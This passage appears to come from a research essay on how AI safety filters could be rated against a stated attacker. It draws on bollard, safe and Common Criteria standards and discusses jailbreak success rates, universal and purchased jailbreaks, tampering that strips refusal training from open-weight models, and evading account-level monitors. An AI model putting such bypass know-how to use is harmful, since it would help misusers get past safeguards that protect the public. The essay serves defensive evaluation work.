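On January 1, 2025, before the new bollards were in place, a man drove a pickup into the New Year's crowd and killed 14 people. He squeezed past a parked police car by driving on the pavement, but Mott MacDonald had modelled only vehicles that entered on the roadway. His truck, an electric F-150 Lightning, was also heavier and faster than the one in the model. A source familiar with the city's planning told Reuters that the new bollards "wouldn't have made any difference".

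The attacker used a route that the city had not modelled, so the low rating did not cause these deaths. The rating would have mattered in the attacks that the city had modelled, and a stronger bollard in the roadway would have helped only with those. For AI filters, unmodelled attacks are probably a harder problem than low ratings, because there are far more ways to phrase a request than to drive into a street.

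The council opened an investigation within days. In December 2025 police and public works officials proposed swing gates that would take 22 to 23 weeks to install, according to New Orleans City Council's *Governmental Affairs Committee Meeting Summary* (2025). ALT 92.3 reported that in early 2026 the gates, which would cost about $1.5 million, were still under consideration and officers were moving temporary barricades into place by hand every night. The planned gates are rated for 40 mph, which is well above the speed of any turn in Mott MacDonald's model but below the straight runs at 50 and 70 mph.

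### Fifteen minutes with a drill

Burglary ratings for safes measure how long a safe resists attack. UL 687, the American standard for burglary-resistant safes, sets the tools and the time for each rating. A TL-15 label means that testers with hand tools, drills and other portable power tools could not open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through it in 15 minutes. TL-30 doubles the time and adds tools such as abrasive cutting wheels, and TRTL-30 adds cutting torches. The suffix "x6" means that the testers could attack all six sides of the safe.

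These minutes are net working time, counted only while a tool is at work on the safe. The clock stops when the testers change a drill bit, rest or discuss what to do next. They also study the manufacturer's drawings beforehand and choose the tools and the point of attack. A burglar without the drawings would usually need much longer than the rated time, so the rating is conservative.

Red teams that report how many hours they took to break an AI filter need a similar rule about which time counts. Five hours of typing prompts is a different result from five hours that include reading about the model and waiting for an automated search to finish.

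UL's minutes are comparable only between safes that faced the same tools. The European standard, EN 1143-1, converts different tools into a common measure called the resistance unit:

resistance value = Σ(t × c) + ΣB

Here t is the net working time in minutes, c is a coefficient for the tool in use, and B is a basic value that each tool adds once, however briefly the testers use it. More powerful tools have higher coefficients. If testers open the door after 8 minutes with a tool that has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 20 (invented numbers), the attack scores 8 × 10 + 20 = 100 units.

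The testers look for the attack with the lowest score, and that score determines the grade. Grade II requires at least 80 units for full access and grade III requires 120, so a safe that the 100-unit attack opens can be grade II at best. Partial access, which means a hole big enough to reach through, has separate and mostly lower thresholds.

This is closer to what an AI rating needs than a list of permitted tools, because attackers on AI systems can use computation or more queries in place of their own time. But the committee that chose the coefficients for safes had long experience of drills and torches. Nobody has comparable experience of converting automated search into hours of skilled work.

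### Scoring the attack after finding it

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, including operating systems, network equipment and smartcards. The developer states what the product protects and under what assumptions, and a licensed laboratory looks for ways to break it. The evaluators can consider any attack within those assumptions and aren't limited to a fixed list of tools. They score each attack by how much it demands of the attacker, which the scheme calls its attack potential.

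The scheme's evaluation methodology assigns points for five factors. The table scores an invented attack on a piece of software, using the point values from version 3.1.

| Factor | Scale | Invented attack | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 19 for more than six months | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 8 for several kinds of expert | One expert | 6 |
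| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 11 for critical secrets | Restricted documents | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 10 for difficult access | Easy access | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 9 for several bespoke kinds | An elaborate attack program | 4 |
| Total | | | 18 |

An attack that totals between 14 and 19 requires "moderate" attack potential. If the evaluators find no easier attack, the product counts as resistant to attackers one level down, called "enhanced-basic". For the highest level of resistance, every attack that works must score at least 25. The certificate lists the exact version of the product and the level of vulnerability analysis it passed.

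The points are judgements, and adding them up assumes that plenty of one resource can make up for a shortage of another. An evaluator who thought the invented attack needed sensitive documents instead of restricted ones would give it 7 points for knowledge instead of 3. That would bring the total to 22 and raise the product's rating by one level. But evaluators have to explain their reasoning for each factor, so a sceptical buyer would know which number to dispute.

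### From $1,000 to $1 billion

The fourth scheme concerns AI, but it covers the theft of model weights. RAND (2024) defined five categories of attacker, which it calls operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5). The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
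| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure without access, or an insider's access |
| OC4, leading cyber institutions | 100, from various professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
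| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades |

Each category has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. The higher levels come with weaker assurances. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the highest-priority state operations.

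RAND defined the attackers first and derived the defences from them. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover. They scored how feasible each method was for each category of attacker, from 1 to 5. They generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters. The experts agreed much more about the three less capable categories of attacker (OC1 to OC3) than about the two most capable, so the upper security levels are less certain.

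RAND's levels resemble a building code more than a crash test. A company works towards a level by adopting a list of measures. These include penetration tests, but no tester has to imitate an OC3 attacker and fail. RAND describes the lists as a starting point, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. They are useful for planning, but a company that has adopted every measure at SL3 has weaker evidence of security than the maker of a safe that testers failed to open in 30 minutes.

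Insiders are hard to place on a single scale. RAND puts them in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate. An insider has much less money and expertise than a syndicate, but has access. This is a good reason for an AI filter's threat envelope to state attacker budget and access level separately.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same categories to the theft of research ideas. It found that several methods, such as using exposed passwords, were feasible even for OC1 attackers, mostly because of defenders' mistakes. RAND's original report leaves out the misuse of a model through its ordinary interface, which safety filters mainly exist to prevent, and attacker profiles for that kind of misuse need different details. Still, a rating for a hosted model's filters is more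 useful if the weights are hard to steal.

### What a burglar has to do again each time

Ratings for bollards and safes also benefit from some facts about physical attacks that may not hold for attacks on AI.

The tools used in barrier tests change slowly. The State Department's first test, in 1985, used a 15,000-pound truck at 30, 40 and 50 mph, and ASTM still included that weight and those speeds among its options in 2023. By 2003, the State Department had realised that rigidly attached ballast was changing the truck's strength, and it switched to strapped-down drums of soil. Testers of AI safety filters would have to revise their attacks far more often.

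Someone attacking a physical barrier has to be there in person. Fifteen minutes of resistance is useful because a burglar makes noise and a guard may come, and the driver of a truck usually gets only one run at the bollards. Someone attacking an AI filter can fail a thousand times from another country. The closest equivalent to the guard is monitoring that leads the developer to ban an account, which helps only if it detects the failed attempts and the attacker can't easily open another account. Without such monitoring, a filter that takes five hours to break mostly just delays the attacker by five hours.

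The biggest difference between safes and AI filters is that an attack on a filter can be copied. A burglar who has opened one TL-30 safe must spend the working time again on the next one, and so must every other burglar. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, anyone who has it can reuse it without repeating the effort of finding it. RAND describes a milder version of this among state hackers. An analyst might price a method of breaking into a web browser at $500,000, but an agency that already has one can reuse it for much less.

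The points in Common Criteria show how far a rating could fall. Suppose the expert in the example posts the finished attack program online. A layman can now run it in under a day, with public information and standard equipment, so four of the five factors drop to zero. The attack's score falls from 18 points to 1, although the product hasn't changed.

Defenders of ratings can reasonably reply that Common Criteria has certified software and smartcards for years, even though attacks on those products can also be copied. A published exploit for an operating system works on every unpatched machine. Laboratories still certify a particular version, and if someone publishes an easy attack, the developer has to fix the product and may need a new evaluation. On this view, copying shortens the life of a rating but doesn't make it meaningless.

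The smartcard industry has changed the scoring in its version of the table. Each factor gets two scores, one for finding the attack and one for repeating it on another card, and the two are added together. An attack that takes an expert months to develop but that anyone can repeat in an hour therefore scores much lower than one that needs a laboratory every time.

This reply is mostly right, and it refutes the claim that nobody can rate a product when attacks on it spread. It is weaker evidence that AI filters can earn high ratings. Many attacks on smartcards still require physical access to the card and expensive equipment, so the cards keep some of the protection that safes have. Evaluators at the higher levels can also study a card's design and work out why an attack should fail. A filter learns its behaviour from data, and even its developer has no design document that explains which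 inputs will get through. Evaluators mostly have to search for such inputs, and if they find none, it is hard to know how much that proves.

Filter ratings could still usefully borrow the smartcard industry's two scores, preferably without adding them together. One score could measure how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, and the other how hard it is to use that jailbreak once it is public. For most filters the second score would probably be close to zero, so the difficulty of finding a jailbreak would protect people only while its finders kept it secret.

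## Describing the attacker: resources and access

A crash barrier test specifies the vehicle's weight and shape. An attacker's resources are harder to specify because they aren't all measured in the same unit. A microbiologist with $500 and a wealthy person who failed school biology are both limited attackers, but they need different things from an AI model and would get past its filters in different ways. RAND's five categories of attackers who might steal model weights combine skill, people, time and money into a single scale, so neither of these two would fit well into any category.

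*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) separates an attacker's resources. Its taxonomy, which began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, has six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
| --- | --- |
| Technical sophistication (with AI) | Prompts existing products; runs own copy of a model; builds workflows around models; changes a model's weights; makes breakthroughs |
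| Domain knowledge | None; knows the concepts and can follow a protocol; some specific expertise; works and troubleshoots independently; mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a cluster of up to four; 4 to 12 people; 12 to 30 with defined roles; 30 to 100 under central command; a larger institution |
| Infrastructure | Public resources; restricted or institutional access; own purpose-built facilities; large-scale facilities |
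| Money | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
| Time horizon | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have actually spent. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 fell in the lowest two tiers. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. These figures cover whole attacks, so they show what an attacker might have available, not what getting past a filter costs. The time tiers have a weaker basis, drawing on how long terrorists planned and how long hackers stayed undetected inside a network, which Zhang acknowledges are different phases of an attack.

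Two of Zhang's worked examples show why a single capability scale isn't enough. One is a radicalised graduate microbiologist who works alone for months with under $1,000 and a shared university laboratory. The other is a criminal group of five that has up to $1 million and works for a week at most. The microbiologist mostly needs help with planning, while the group needs information about its targets, and calling both "moderately capable" would hide that difference. A test with biology novices would represent both attackers poorly.

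The examples also show how easy it is to assign the wrong tier. Zhang describes the microbiologist as having little experience beyond consumer AI products, but assigns the tier for people who run their own models. The criminal group rents its infrastructure, but gets the tier for actors who own theirs. If the taxonomy's inventor can be off by a tier, other users will be too, so a rating should describe its attacker in plain words as well as in codes.

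### Who counts as a novice

Zhang also compared how the safety policies of twelve AI developers described attackers as of April 2026. These policies set out how a company will handle severe risks, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia didn't describe an attacker for either risk. Most of the others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", often without defining them.

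Where the policies give definitions, they disagree. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate science or engineering degree. OpenAI calls anyone with a basic relevant technical background a "novice". Microsoft's example of medium skill is a science or engineering education. The same chemistry graduate could be a novice under OpenAI's policy and a medium-skilled actor under Microsoft's. The developer Magic came closest to a usable description, with a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computation. Major developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have largely published no such descriptions. Zhang names DeepSeek and MiniMax.

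The labels used to describe attackers affect test results. Zhang asks whether an evaluation should give the attacker 5 attempts or 100. The choice matters because even if a filter rarely fails on a single attempt, the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of attempts. A policy that mentions only a "low-skilled actor" gives the tester no reason to choose either number.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice more precisely, as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) It counts something as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Testers can use those figures, but the definition doesn't cover skill with AI, and someone who knows no virology may be very good at jailbreaking.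 Zhang's taxonomy is better on this point because it scores the two kinds of skill separately.

Some of Zhang's attributes matter more than others for a filter rating. A private laboratory doesn't help an attacker get a prompt past a classifier, but domain knowledge probably does, because someone who can't recognise a wrong answer can't tell whether a jailbreak has worked.

### The access ladder

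Access needs its own field because none of the six attributes records how the attacker reaches the model. The table gives five levels of access. The details vary by developer, but fewer safety layers generally remain at levels further down the table.

| Access level | What the attacker can do | What still stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer chat | Type prompts and upload files | Refusal training, classifiers, activation monitors and account review |
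| Programming interface | Send prompts automatically and in bulk | Usually the same layers, with limits on the rate of requests |
| Vetted-user tier | Use a version with relaxed filters | Identity checks and usually monitoring; weaker refusals and classifiers in the permitted field |
| Fine-tuning service | Train the model further on the developer's servers | Screening of the training data, classifiers and account review, if the developer runs them; refusal training may not survive |
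| Downloadable weights | Copy, change and run the model privately | Refusal training until someone removes it, and any gaps in what the model knows |

The red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that attackers get through even with every layer in place. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when they get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success. The figure appears alongside results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, so it may not apply to direct requests for help with a weapon.

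An attacker with access to a programming interface can write a program to send queries instead of typing them. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated searches generally need many queries, which are much easier to send through a programming interface than through a chat window. A test result from the chat window therefore shouldn't be applied to the programming interface, even if both lead to the same model with the same classifiers.

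Vetted tiers replace some of the filtering with trust in the user. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, gives the example of verified medical researchers who get a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. It recommends monitoring such users more closely, but adds that detailed monitoring may be inappropriate if they handle sensitive or classified information. In that case the developer has to rely mainly on the identity check to prevent misuse. The forum does not measure how well these controls work. SecureBio's test of an early GPT-6.2 Astra without its biology classifiers gives some idea of what an attacker could gain if they failed, though a real vetted tier might keep more of the model's protection.

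An identity check also does little against someone who passes it with genuine credentials. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) singles out insiders as a distinct risk because they bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. An attacker statement for a vetted tier should therefore specify whether the attacker is an outsider with false papers or a real researcher with bad intentions.

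With a fine-tuning service, the customer supplies training data and the developer keeps the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that such services can override safety guardrails even in hosted models. The developer can screen the data, test the model before and after fine-tuning, and keep separate classifiers around the fine-tuned model. But the Frontier Model Forum lists these checks among its promising research directions, not its current methods. A rating for the ordinary interface shouldn't extend to a fine-tuned version unless someone has tested that version.

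### How long safeguards last in open weights

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer see who uses the model, ban an account or withdraw a faulty version. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own classifiers, but an attacker with a private copy can run the model without them. The remaining question is how much additional training it would take to remove the safeguards inside the model.

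Refusal training often fails when an attacker can tamper with the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, and every model's safeguards failed against at least one. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 on how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and each model's highest score was above 0.74. The score measures the quality of the harmful help, so it doesn't mean that the models complied with 74% of requests.

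The researchers also required each tampered model to keep at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. This kept them from counting models that agreed to everything but were too damaged to be useful. Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model with added defences, and those mostly failed too. All 21 were small, with no more than about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), so the scores may not carry over to frontier models.

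Larger models are probably more dangerous once an attacker has removed their safeguards. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), from FAR.AI, examined Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It multiplied each model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. After the researchers removed the safeguards, this product grew with model size, mainly because the larger models knew more. These models are old now, but the same reason should apply to newer ones.

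Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works much better than adding safeguards afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested 6.9-billion-parameter language models trained on filtered data. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. A step is one round of adjustments to the weights. Earlier safeguards, applied after the main training, had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps.

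A rating needs to express the ten thousand training steps in terms of the attacker's budget. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so these steps come to about 10¹⁹ operations, or less than a day on one high-end AI chip. The computation would fit easily into Zhang's lowest money tier, although assembling the text and running the training would take skill and time. The test therefore shows that filtering beat the alternatives by a wide margin, but it doesn't show that filtering would stop a determined attacker with $30,000.

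There are two further reasons for caution. Hossain and colleagues point out that researchers often report that tampering defences resist thousands of steps, while outside testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred. Tse and colleagues note that a model can still use information it never learned if the attacker supplies it in the prompt.

Results for specialised biological models are less encouraging. The developers of Evo 2 trained it on DNA but left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers recovered a modest part of the missing ability through further training. In October 2026 AISI found that filtering was effective and selective in protein models, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

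Most attackers won't need to strip a model's safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can do it and publish the result for ordinary users to download. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on such modified models. How much these models help a criminal depends on the task. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that AISI tested 14 models and found they gave little practical help with fraud, though "uncensored" open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed models with guardrails.

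For open weights, then, it makes sense to rate the most dangerous version that the stated attacker could make or download. Developers seldom test for this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which anyone had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

### Why a rating belongs to a deployment

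A model can have several deployments at once, as with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, or one after another, as with Z.AI's GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 first. Wider access and a programming interface followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. Each stage would have needed its own rating.

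Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express the same idea as a formula:

expected harm under a release condition = s × expected harm through a public interface

Here s is 1 for a public programming interface, less than 1 for access restricted to trusted users, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. These values are illustrative, and the paper describes the evidence for this part of its model as the weakest. The formula is a good reason to rate each deployment separately, but it can't yet convert a rating for one deployment into a rating for another.

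Separate ratings also have a drawback, because an attacker can choose where to attack. If a developer offers a well-defended chat product and also publishes the model's weights, the chat product's rating is useful to its customers but shows very little about how well the public is protected from the model. A rating should therefore list the other ways people can get the same model. Attackers can also use other companies' models. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even a perfect filter on a closed model might therefore keep a cyber capability out of reach for only about half a year.

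### One attacker, written out

A complete attacker statement might read as follows. The attacker and the numbers are invented.

> The attacker is one person working alone for up to six weeks, with $30,000 to spend. They have a science degree but no training in virology. They can run an open-weight model at home but cannot modify one. They have no laboratory or restricted equipment. They reach this deployment through its public API, with all production safeguards on, using up to five accounts that pass the normal identity check. They may hire help, buy jailbreaks and use any AI tool on public sale on the date of the test, all within the budget. They have no help from insiders and no access to the vetted tier, the fine-tuning service or the weights.

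In Zhang's tiers, this person is at level 2 for technical sophistication, domain knowledge and money, level 1 for organisation and infrastructure, and level 4 for time. The statement gives an exact sum because level 2 for money covers $1,000 to $50,000, and a filter that stops someone at the bottom of that range may not stop someone at the top.

The testers don't have to be novices. Clymer and colleagues want a red team that is more competent on average than the novices it stands in for, so that any error overstates the risk. If the team fails within the stated budget and time, real novices will probably fail too. If it succeeds, the result is harder to interpret, because the team may have relied on skill that novices lack.

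### What the attacker can buy, borrow or automate

Several sentences in that statement are there because the attributes aren't independent. Zhang defines financial capacity as what an attacker can acquire, including staff, computing power and ready-made exploits. Someone with $1 million and no technical ability can hire a person who has it, so a low score for sophistication means little if the score for money is high. Money can also improve performance directly by buying computation. AISI found that AI models succeeded at more cyber tasks when testers allowed them more of it. Testers should therefore get the attacker's budget and be free to spend it, instead of working under a fixed description of the attacker's skills.

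Bought jailbreaks are the most awkward case. Suppose a skilled team does $200,000 worth of work to find a universal jailbreak, then sells it to a hundred people for $3,000 each. The filter cost $200,000 to break, but each buyer got past it for a tenth of the novice's budget. Clymer and colleagues would give the red team money to buy jailbreaks as a novice might. They also propose that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them. That would help where the developer can watch a market, but a jailbreak passed privately between friends has no visible price.

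Monitors often look at one account at a time, while an attacker may have dozens. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some classifiers miss a harmful project when the attacker spreads it over several accounts. Having many accounts also makes bans less effective. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of bans separately. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score, while a second team measures how hard it is to get a new account. If an attack runs into forty bans, the delay is 80 hours when each new account takes two hours to set up, but just over three hours when it takes five minutes. A rating that doesn't state a limit on accounts could be wrong by the difference.

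AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, weaken the description further. Zhang's organisation tiers are based mostly on the number of people, but one person with a team of agents may be able to do work that used to take several. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that undoing the safeguards in biological models has taken time and skill, and that coding agents could reduce the need for both. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that, for an attacker with a capable AI assistant, resistance to tampering depends largely on cost. AISI has also tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. Rebuilding a tool would let an attacker avoid access controls on the original altogether.

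The evidence that AI can replace expertise is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that on computer-based biology tasks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But in a randomised study of 153 people, models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory work. Getting past a filter is computer work, so the first result is probably the better guide here.

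The invented statement ties the attacker's AI tools to the date of the test because "one person for six weeks" will describe a stronger attacker next year, even if the person, the money and the filter stay the same. Testers also need to use those tools, or they will be imitating an attacker from a year or two ago.

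## Choosing the attacks: fixed tests, adaptive attacks and proofs

An attacker with $30,000 and five accounts could try many methods, and testers have time for only some of them. A rating therefore has to specify which classes of attack the testers used. Researchers have done this precisely for years with image classifiers, which are machine-learning models that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" and "lorry".

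### Eight steps out of 255

More than a decade ago, researchers found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. To compare defences, they settled on limits on the size of the change. A digital picture stores each colour value as a number from 0 to 255. Under the usual limit for small pictures, written 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8. The attacker also knows everything about the classifier, including its weights.

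*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for classifiers under these conditions. It ranks them by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit. Nobody can try every possible change, so the leaderboard uses a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack and counts a picture as safe if they all fail.

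*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four programs. Two of them repeatedly adjust the picture in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the last tries out changes without using the classifier's internals. Each program runs only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified. AutoAttack has no settings to adjust, so a researcher can't weaken the test by choosing bad ones. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the gap was more than 10%.

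On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, an ordinary classifier labels about 95% of unaltered pictures correctly but none under attack. According to RobustBench, a well-known defence from 2018 labels 44% correctly under attack, and the current leader, from 2024, labels 73.71%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a partly random classifier, a type that RobustBench doesn't accept.

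In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading model on 300 million synthetic pictures. They predicted that with more data and computation, robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. Reaching human performance by existing methods would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. In their small study, people also scored about 90%, because the attack had altered around a tenth of the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. The limit on the attacker's changes, though carefully chosen, was therefore slightly too loose.

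Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest why progress has been so slow. Pictures that an ordinary classifier confidently labels "cat" vary in almost all of the 3,072 directions in which a CIFAR-10 picture can vary, while real pictures of cats vary in about 20. Nearly any picture is therefore close to one that the classifier would label a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to have narrower categories, as this explanation predicts.

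Making classifiers robust also makes them less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers on the leaderboard with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, and found the robust ones 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. This loss of accuracy is the equivalent of over-refusal. RobustBench lists accuracy on unaltered pictures next to robust accuracy.

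To standardise the attacks, Croce and colleagues had to restrict which defences they accepted. AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of some designs, so they excluded classifiers that behave randomly, run their own search before answering, or give attackers no gradient, which would show how each small change to the input affects the result. Developers of AI filters could hardly accept such rules, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and production safeguards combine several layers.

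For the models it accepts, RobustBench uses results from adaptive attacks as well as AutoAttack. Its website describes adaptive attacks as impossible to standardise "by definition". AutoAttack also responds to its target, but it follows the same procedure every time. The leaderboard ranks each model by its lowest score from any attack. An add-on called MeanSparse raised the leading model's score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. Under an attack tailored to the add-on, the score fell to 73.10%, slightly worse than without it.

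### What a proof adds

A failed attack doesn't prove that a picture is safe, since a better attack might succeed. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound, while a mathematical proof gives a lower bound. The developers of one model on the leaderboard proved that at least 32.24% of its answers were correct and safe from any attack within the limit. AutoAttack gave 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. But this certainty came with much lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, only 45% of which the model labels correctly.

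Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that works with any classifier, however large. Randomized smoothing replaces a single answer with a vote:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each. The strength of the noise is σ (sigma).
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Return the label that wins most often, and calculate a cautious estimate, p, of its share of the vote.

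If p is more than half, the winning label stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than the certified radius:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original picture. If 90% of the cloud gets the label "cat", the worst case for the defender is a straight border 1.28σ from the centre, with a different label for everything beyond it. The attacker has to move the centre by 1.28σ to put half of the cloud beyond that border. The attacker would have to move the centre at least as far if the border had any other shape.

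The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, with each value running from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can change one value by about 163 steps out of 255, or a thousand values by about 5 steps each.

Within that radius, the guarantee holds against every attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. It applies to one picture at a time and to the voting system, not the original classifier. It shows that the attacker can't change the label, but the label may still be wrong. Because p comes from a sample, the calculated radius may also be too large, though the chance of this is at most 0.1% in the main experiments.

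Each certificate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, required 100,000 noisy copies and took 110 seconds. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of the photographs at a radius of 0.5, but for only 12% at a radius of 3. Certifying against larger changes requires stronger noise, which also makes the classifier less accurate when nobody is attacking it.

These radii are small compared with the changes RobustBench allows its attacker to make. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 steps gives a total change of about 1.74, nearly three times the radius in the example. The proof and the leaderboard cover different sets of changes, so a smoothed classifier with a certificate at 0.64 could still fail under the leaderboard's conditions.

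### Why text has no 8/255

The limit on changes to a picture is meant to keep the right answer the same. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that jailbreaks have no such natural limit. Instructions for a weapon are the wrong answer to any prompt, so there is no reason to count only prompts that resemble some original. The attacker also doesn't need to hide the changes from a human reader.

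The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much a sentence's meaning has changed. Adding "not" reverses the meaning with a single edit, and translation preserves it even though every word changes. Rando and colleagues see little hope of building defences on firm principles when neither the harm nor the attack has a formal definition. They are probably right about jailbreaks in general, but researchers have proved guarantees against some narrow classes of attack.

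Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, studied attackers who add text to a harmful request to disguise it. Their method, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added no more tokens than the method removes, one of those versions must be the original request. The system is then certain to block the disguised request if the filter catches the original.

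With a filter built on the language model Llama 2 and additions of up to 20 tokens, the guarantee covered 92% of a set of harmful prompts, and the system let through 97% of harmless ones. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request, because removing text won't recover the original wording. It also doesn't cover the 8% of harmful prompts that the filter missed even with nothing added.

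The number of times the filter has to run depends on where the attacker may add text. With up to 20 tokens added at the end of the prompt, it has to run 21 times. If the attacker may insert them as a block anywhere in a prompt of 100 tokens, it has to run about 2,000 times. If the attacker may scatter them, it has to run more than 10²⁰ times, which no developer could do. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster methods that check only some of the possibilities, but these don't provide the guarantee.

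Other researchers have applied smoothing to text. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters in the prompt. This disrupts one class of attack, the strings of near-gibberish that programs add to a request. Altering 10% of the characters in such a string could cut its success rate to below 1%. Altering a few characters would probably not stop a persuasive paragraph written by a human attacker.

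Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, instead hide a random selection of tokens in each of many versions of the prompt and take a vote over them. They aim to guarantee protection against edits to a limited number of tokens. Showing the model more tokens helps it understand the request, but makes each version more likely to include something the attacker wrote.

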